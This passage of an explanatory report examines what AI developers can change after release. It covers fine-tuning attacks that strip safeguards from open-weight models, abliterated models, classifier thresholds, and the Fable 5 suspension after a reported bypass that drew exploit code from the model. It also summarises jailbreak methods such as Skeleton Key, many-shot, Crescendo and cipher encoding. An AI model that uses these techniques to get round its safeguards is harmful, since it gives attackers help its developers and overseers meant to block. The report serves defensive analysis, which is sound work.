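CRL made almost no difference under the worst attack. TAR helped a little, but the defended model had lost more than half its ability before any attack. Somewhat less than a third of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. A developer willing to accept such a loss could get a similar effect by publishing a much weaker model.

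Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. The defences did better when the researchers limited the attacker to 64 training steps and data that was only 2 percent harmful. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster cut the score for Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. These limits might be realistic for a customer who fine-tunes a model through a provider's service, where the provider can inspect the data, but someone with their own copy of the model has no reason to observe them.

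According to Hossain and colleagues, who cite Casper's review, papers on these defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best defences lasted only several hundred when other researchers attacked them. Casper and colleagues conclude that with enough data and training, people can undo any model's safeguards. They think defences can at most make this laborious.

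### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Users can't persuade a model to explain how to make a weapon if it never learned how. For the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford removed harmful material from a model's training data before training. The institute reports that this was over ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training, and that it did not significantly reduce performance.

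Casper and colleagues report that filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model, although the filter also discarded many harmless documents. To restore the missing knowledge, an attacker has to collect the material that the developer removed and recognise which of it is correct. If the model still has the knowledge but refuses to answer, he needs only to change its behaviour.

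Somebody could still do this once and publish the result, as people do with abliterated models, which have had their refusals removed. But hobbyists remove refusals for many innocuous reasons, including annoyance at being refused, while few people both know enough to teach a model about biological weapons and want to share the result. The small number of such people is probably a better reason for optimism than the tenfold figure.

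Later results have been mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Wallace and colleagues that found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. They suggest that filtering works when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a narrow topic or a general tendency such as rudeness. Filtering also offers little protection when the user can supply the missing knowledge, since a model that can read scientific papers may be able to use a document that was not in its training data.

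Filtering is least promising for hacking, because attacking a program takes largely the same knowledge as fixing it. Z.ai did the opposite, specifically training GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### One model removed, thousands left

Few people need to remove safeguards themselves. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". The count includes only models whose uploaders chose those tags, and it probably includes many versions of the same few models. These models are also a small share of the site, which hosted over 200,000 text-generating models a year earlier, according to CFG.

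Hugging Face bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November the same uploader still offered an unrestricted version of a different model and another abliterated GLM-5.3, for which users had to accept some conditions. Other uploaders also offered models they described as built for offensive hacking. Hugging Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left others.

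The policy depends on a model's intended purpose, which is hard to judge from the file. An abliterated model answers questions about both explosives and embarrassing illnesses. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". If Hugging Face goes by the description, an uploader can keep a model online by giving it an innocuous name. If it bans every model with its refusals removed, it will also cut off security testers and researchers, and somebody will have to test thousands of uploads to find the untagged ones.

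Taking down models that have had their safeguards removed still has some value. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but that offering everyone a model with the safeguards already removed is different.

### Old versions stay in use

If a developer publishes a safer version, people who liked the old model for its faults will keep it. Researchers call a saved version of a model a checkpoint. A superseded checkpoint is one that stays in circulation after a newer version replaces it.

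Console makers could pressure owners to update by requiring new firmware for new games. An AI developer could similarly make its safer model more capable, so that users have a reason to switch. But if the developer publishes the new model's weights too, an attacker can download them and remove the refusals. The developer has leverage only if it keeps the new model on its own servers.

More training can also improve an old model. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all its gains to further training. Kumari reports that on one of Anthropic's internal tests, which measured whether models could take complete control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent of 100 tasks and GLM-5.2 in none. That difference alone isn't conclusive, since a model with a true success rate of 3 percent would fail all 100 tasks about one time in 20. But Z.ai also reports a 50 percent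 gain on its own coding test. People who downloaded the older weights in June therefore had a model that could become considerably more dangerous if they could afford the training. Better software around a model, such as tools that let it run programs and check its own work, may improve its performance more cheaply.

On the other hand, attackers can soon replace any given model with a better one. In July the UK AI Security Institute reported tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it had picked as candidates for the most capable open-weight model at hacking. CAISI then found that a newer model, Kimi K3, outperformed GLM-5.2, and by September CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 above every other open-weight model. Even if Z.ai could have recalled GLM-5.2 that month, attackers would have lost little.

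This makes each release less important, but it doesn't undo any of them. The best open-weight model released so far sets a minimum for what an attacker can use, and that minimum can only rise.

An old model may also become less dangerous over time. The exploits that a model could write in 2026 will work on fewer machines as software makers fix flaws and owners install the patches. A model that can find new flaws will stay useful to attackers for longer. Defenders can run newer models over the same programs and fix the flaws an older one would have found, but devices that nobody updates will remain exposed.

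Defences against biological attacks are much harder to update. If a model could give somebody correct instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, those instructions would still be correct ten years later, and nobody can send out a patch for human immune systems. Vaccines and early detection would help, but vaccines take far longer to develop and deliver than a browser update, and some people would refuse them. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should therefore worry more about lasting biological knowledge than about a temporary lead in hacking. Data filtering has also shown its best results in biology.

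### The case for publishing weights

The public knows much of what it does about the weaknesses of open-weight models because researchers could download them. Anthropic could abliterate GLM-5.3 without anyone's permission, but Z.ai couldn't run the same test on Claude. Casper and colleagues write that DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers behind TamperBench, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that open-weight models remain essential to research and accountability, and that the weaknesses may not be unique to them.

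Defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used the Chinese model for its defence after a leading commercial model had refused. The refusal is understandable because people investigating an attack ask about malicious code in much the same way as people preparing one. Udinmwen's *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (2026) credits GLM-5.2 with containing the attack and notes the irony that the United States was then considering a ban on open-weight models.

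A provider could solve this problem without publishing weights by approving known defenders in advance, as Anthropic did when it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. But approval takes time that a company under attack doesn't have, and a provider is likely to choose large organisations first. For this reason, Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. Z.ai was promoting its own product, but volunteers maintain a lot of important software, and few of them could expect to be given access.

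The example is a better argument for having capable open-weight models than for publishing each one as soon as it is ready. Hugging Face managed with GLM-5.2, which was not the most capable model. According to The Straits Times, the US standards agency NIST, which includes CAISI, estimated that even GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems. Defenders with access to those systems can use the gap to find and fix flaws, and everyone else still gets the open model later.

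CFG proposes deciding separately whether to release each model's weights. Because nobody can recall the weights once they are published, testing has to come first and include fine-tuning by people trying to elicit the model's most harmful behaviour. The main weakness, as CFG acknowledges, is that one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

### What defenders can still change

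The size of the best models helps defenders somewhat after release. Tom's Hardware argues that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a usable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. Even compressed to 350 gigabytes, the model needs five server chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which rules out a home computer. A criminal group could still afford to run it. Anthropic's costs imply a price of about $2 per chip per hour, so eight chips, enough to leave some working memory, would cost about $16 an hour.

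Most people who want to use such a model will therefore rent the hardware or pay somebody else to run the model for them. A commercial host can watch requests, add a classifier and close accounts, like the operator of any served system, but it may choose not to. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that sells access to models with their refusals removed, including GLM-5.3, for security testing. The company lets customers add their own restrictions, but it had not yet introduced robust identity checks. Attackers will look for the host with the fewest checks, so rules for hosts will help only if they cover nearly all hosts. A company that only rents out chips also sees much less of what its customers do.

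Defenders can also strengthen the systems that attackers target. According to Fasano and colleagues, organisations with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 came out. Those organisations had a head start of about four months. Based on Kenna and Cyentia's figures for how fast organisations install patches, more than a quarter of vulnerable machines would still lack a patch four months after its release, and the software makers can't have had every patch ready on the first day of the head start.

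Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it finished its safety tests and gave selected security partners early access. Until the weights were released, it could still have changed the model or cancelled the release. But even if the partners had found every flaw and the software makers had released patches on the first day, organisations patching at the same rate would have fixed only about a quarter of their machines within the two weeks.

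## Served models: what a provider can change after release

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can keep changing the model, the programs around it and who may use it after release. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5, its newest model for the general public, for every customer within five hours of receiving a government order. It restored the model 19 days later with a new safety classifier.

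### From closing an account to withdrawing a model

Providers seldom publish how long their changes take, so the times in this table are rough estimates of the technical work alone.

| Change | Rough time | Effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close an account | Minutes | Stops one user | He may open another |
| Change the model's instructions | Minutes to hours | Adds text that the model receives with every request | A jailbreak may get the model to ignore the text |
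| Move a classifier's threshold | Minutes to hours | Blocks more suspicious requests | Blocks more harmless ones too |
| Retrain a classifier | Days | Blocks a technique that the old classifier missed | Variants may still work |
| Retrain the model's weights | Weeks or longer | Changes how the model itself responds | May change other behaviour |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | Stops everyone | Honest customers lose the service |

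Withdrawing a model is the most drastic measure, though it can be almost as quick as closing an account. OpenAI used two milder measures on the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. It first changed the model's instructions, then restored the previous version, which took about a day.

A classifier scores each request, and the provider blocks those that score above a threshold. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that it blocks anyway. It can widen or narrow this margin, and it made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block all help with ransomware and, for now, exploit writing, even though security professionals write exploits as part of their job. The classifiers are meant to allow debugging. The margin lies mostly among tasks in between, such as scanning publicly accessible systems.

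Suppose a provider receives ten million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. At one threshold, its classifier catches 90 percent of the harmful requests and blocks 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. At a stricter threshold, it catches 98 percent and blocks 1 percent. The stricter setting stops 80 more harmful requests a day and blocks about 90,000 more harmless ones. These figures are invented, but a provider faces this trade-off with any classifier that makes mistakes.

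Retraining can improve the classifier on both counts, because it may learn to distinguish requests it used to confuse. Retraining the classifier is also quicker than retraining the main model, which is larger and does many other things that engineers have to test again. In Constitutional Classifiers++, a design Anthropic published in January 2026, one classifier screens all traffic using little compute and passes suspicious exchanges to a second that uses more. In principle, engineers could retrain either classifier without changing the main model.

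### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive work. Amazon researchers soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

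*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next, partly from unnamed sources. Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had received no earlier warning. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the request.

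Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time and had both models offline by 10 pm. The order was an export control that barred foreign nationals from using them, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off all its customers, although the order did not require this. With a reliable check, Americans could have kept using Fable 5.

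A first round of talks in Washington had ended without agreement by 16 June. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The 18 days do not show how long a new classifier takes, because Anthropic spent part of that time reviewing the evidence and negotiating, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) does not give the date the classifier was ready.

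Nobody could use the bypass while the model was suspended, so each extra day of delay hurt Anthropic and its customers without helping attackers. If a provider instead leaves a model running while it works on a fix, customers keep their access, but attackers can use the bypass until the fix is ready.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, disputed the order's legal basis, telling Herrera and Nolan that it relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially those available only through an API. The legal threat remained after the technical fix. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* reports that the letter lifting the controls reserved the Commerce Department's right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

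Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. However, the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that the first release was too restrictive.

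Blocking 99 percent of attempts would be weak protection if an attacker could repeat the request. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed. Anthropic says the information the model may still give is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99 percent figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported, so it is not an estimate of how often the model would block a new one.

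Anthropic also tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the suspension kept very little from attackers, who could run Kimi K2.7 on their own machines, where an export order can't disable it.

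Anthropic had an obvious stake in this finding. The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and someone who pressed further might have got more from the bypass. Anthropic denies that the bypass exposed any abilities unique to its strongest models, while officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous ones. But finding and fixing flaws is ordinary defensive work, and it is unsurprising that weaker models could do it.

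### Learning to block a jailbreak from one example

The idea of reacting quickly to jailbreaks, instead of building a safeguard that nobody can break, is older than Fable 5. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) pointed out that people had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of their release. They tested how well a provider could block a new kind of jailbreak after seeing very few examples.

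The researchers used six kinds of attack. For each, they also prepared a variant that the defences would not see in advance, to imitate an attacker who changes methods after a fix.

| Attack | Basic method | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model keeps rewriting the request until it works | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a task, such as completing a table or a program | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
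| Skeleton Key | Asks for a warning before a harmful answer instead of a refusal | Also tells the model to start by agreeing |
| Many-shot | Puts many examples of harmful answers before the request | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Approaches the forbidden topic over several messages | Encodes each message |
| Cipher | Encodes the request with a simple cipher or as character codes | Uses Morse code |

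The study compared five defences. The simplest was a set of text patterns, written by a language model, that blocked any matching request. Another added an instruction to the user's request. A third trained a simple classifier on numerical summaries of requests. The last two adapted an existing safety classifier, one by showing it the known jailbreaks most similar to the request and the other by retraining it.

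All five defences used what the researchers call jailbreak proliferation. A language model took an observed jailbreak and wrote up to 1,000 imitations of it with other harmful requests. The defences could then learn what the imitations had in common instead of memorising one request.

Retraining the classifier worked best. With one example of each attack, it cut the success rate more than 240-fold on new attempts of the same kind and more than 15-fold on the variants, averaged over three models, including GPT-4o. The text patterns also cut the success rate more than 15-fold on new attempts of the same kind, but did much worse on the variants. Without proliferation, about 12 percent of attacks succeeded against the retrained classifier across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3 percent when it was trained on 1,000 imitations per attack.

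The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Anthropic's classifier for Fable 5 did less well on this measure, perhaps because the jailbreaks were different. Honest users almost never send requests in Morse code, but programmers routinely ask for code to be read and its flaws fixed, so a classifier that learns to block such requests will probably block some programmers too. Peng and colleagues warn that their refusal figures may be too favourable, because the classifier had trained on harmless requests from the same collection that they used for the test.

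"Rapid" in the paper's title refers to the number of examples the defence needs. The researchers did not measure how many hours a provider would take, and they assumed that the provider could recognise harmful answers after sending them. In the exposure formula, the experiment gives good reason to expect that writing a fix (F) can be quick, but it did not test detection (D).

No one attacked the retrained classifiers with full knowledge of how they worked, and the researchers acknowledge that such an attacker might find weaknesses specific to the method. UK AISI's later attack with 660,000 queries shows that an attacker who patiently adapts to a classifier's responses can get much further than one who only switches to Morse code.

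Public tests of newer models measure how often jailbreaks succeed on a particular day, but not how long a successful jailbreak keeps working. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, lists a 5.7 percent chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons would break the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4 percent. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 44 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 13 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. To measure how long a jailbreak keeps working, somebody would have to report it to the provider, then repeat the original and some variants after a day, a week and a month.

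### Deciding which jailbreaks to fix first

A provider that receives hundreds of reports has to decide which need fixing immediately. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below.

The level depends on four scores. Capability gain measures how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than the tools they already have, and breadth measures how many tasks it works for. The other two measure how easily someone can turn the jailbreak into an attack and how easily they can learn about it. The provider adds up the scores to get the level, which it may then raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational.

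Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else could find it would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every vulnerability scanner can detect the flaw.

According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the capability gain there was also about zero. But Anthropic and the government disagreed about capability gain, so the scale would have made their dispute clearer without necessarily settling it. When open-weight models improve, a jailbreak can also drop to a lower level on the scale even if nobody has fixed it, because attackers can now get the same help elsewhere. This makes sense if the provider wants to know how much harm its own model adds, but the total danger may have grown.

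Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary measures for the most severe class as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and it invites outside researchers to submit jailbreaks. The draft sets no deadlines for the lower levels.

A provider could set its deadlines from the severity scale. Suppose each level is four times as harmful per day as the one below, and the provider allows one day to fix a critical jailbreak. It could then allow four days for a high-severity jailbreak, 16 for a medium one and 64 for a low one, and the total harm would be the same at each level. The factor of four is invented, and a provider should fix a jailbreak sooner if it is spreading.

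Outside testers have reason to want firm deadlines for fixes. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetable and do not promise to act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, so people without such contacts may find it even harder to get developers to act.

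The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, is working on a common standard for rating jailbreaks. Its proposed system grades them by the capabilities they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The forum also has a voluntary agreement under which developers share information about vulnerabilities and threats (Frontier Model Forum, *Progress Update*). Since some jailbreaks transfer between models, a report to one developer could help others retrain their classifiers before an attacker tries the same method on their models.

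### Where the comparison with spam fails

Google learned about new spam largely from the Gmail users who received and reported it. But a person who jailbreaks a model has usually got the answer they wanted, so they have no reason to report it, and the eventual victim may never learn that a model was involved. The provider therefore has to find the jailbreak itself or hope that a friendly researcher finds and reports it.

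It can do some of this by reviewing conversations after they end. The review can use a larger model, take more time and compare many requests, none of which is practical while a user waits for a reply. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days for this purpose, a policy that it says has real drawbacks with customers. But if Anthropic discovers a jailbreak 100 days after its first use, it can review only the last 30 days. It can block the technique from then on but won't know who used it during the first 70 days.

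Fixing a jailbreak also removes less than fixing a browser flaw does. When Google's engineers add a missing check to Chrome, they remove that particular mistake. A retrained classifier blocks one way of asking, but the model behind it still has the ability the attacker wants, and another way of asking may reach it. The gap between the 240-fold and 15-fold reductions gives some idea of how much protection a provider loses when the attacker makes even a modest change. Retraining the weights to refuse also leaves the ability in place, as abliterated models show.

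How much a late fix helps depends on what the attacker is using the model for. An attacker who needs a model's help to search a company's network for weeks loses that help when the provider blocks the jailbreak, perhaps before doing much damage, but one who wants instructions for making a pathogen may have everything he needs after one conversation. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate on its own when a single answer can cause substantial harm. They expect it to work better when attackers need to use the model for a long time, or when they reveal a jailbreak by trying it on something minor first.

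### If somebody steals the weights

All these powers depend on the weights staying on the provider's servers. A thief who copies the weights has a version the provider can't update, and can remove its safeguards as people do with open-weight models. Stealing Fable 5's weights would be especially valuable because it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and the strict safeguards that distinguish the two products would matter much less to someone who has the weights.

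If someone steals a model's weights, the provider's updates to its service protect only against people who do not have the stolen copy. A government that steals the weights may keep them to itself, and the provider may never find out. If the thief publishes the weights, the provider can ask websites to take them down, but copies will probably keep circulating, as they did when Meta tried this with the first LLaMA weights.

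The size of a model's weights gives defenders a chance to interrupt their theft. If Fable 5's weights took up 1.4 terabytes, as GLM-5.3's do before compression, copying them would take about 31 hours at 100 megabits a second and less than 20 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. A provider can therefore gain time by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that hold the weights, if somebody is watching and can cut the connection.

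### Customers who receive the change late

A provider's change to a served model may not reach every customer at once. Some businesses ask for a fixed, or pinned, version because a change in the model's answers could break their own products. The provider can still put a new classifier in front of a pinned version, but retrained weights reach the customer only when the customer switches to the new version or the provider retires the old one. If the provider keeps the old version available for six months, an attacker who can open an account for it has that long to exploit a weakness that the new weights have fixed.

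This is a milder form of the superseded-checkpoint problem, because the provider can set an end date. It could also bring that date forward in response to a serious weakness, though this would break some customers' products.

Customers who reach a model through another company may also wait longer for changes. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, it started with its own services and promised to restore the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Because the model was offline, the delay only left some customers without it. If a cloud company ran its own copy of a classifier while the model stayed online, a similar delay in updating that copy would leave the old weakness open, as happens with browsers that receive Chromium's fixes later than Chrome does.

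When a company builds an app on a model, the provider may see one account that sends requests for thousands of people. Closing that account to stop one attacker would cut off everyone else, so the provider depends on the company to identify the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) suggests that these companies may need their own classifiers and user monitoring.

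If a provider agrees to keep no record of a customer's conversations, its classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can search past conversations for jailbreaks the classifiers missed. A provider could allow unlogged use only for customers whose identity it has verified, or exclude its strongest models from unlogged use. Anthropic's retention rule for Fable 5 is a version of the second option.

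### What delay and cost can still achieve

The usual reply to these objections is that a safeguard does not have to stop everyone. Anthropic says it aimed to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to use monitoring to quickly shut down any that worked. Many would-be attackers have little money, skill or patience, and some will give up.

Some evidence suggests that providers can raise the cost of misusing their models. In July 2026 FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Its testers broke xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The test did not measure how many attackers a higher price would deter. An attacker who finds Fable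 5 too expensive to break can try Grok 4.5, so the extra protection matters mainly for tasks that the more easily broken models cannot do.

Faster updates raise costs only for attackers who need the model repeatedly. Suppose a new jailbreak costs $20,000 to develop and the provider blocks it after ten days. A gang that wants continuous access has to spend an average of $2,000 a day. If the provider blocks each jailbreak after one day, the gang has to spend $20,000 a day, which may be more than its attacks bring in. An attacker who needs only one answer pays $20,000 in either case, so the initial difficulty of the jailbreak matters far more than the speed of the fix. A provider worried about biological weapons should therefore put most of its effort into safeguards that work on the first day.
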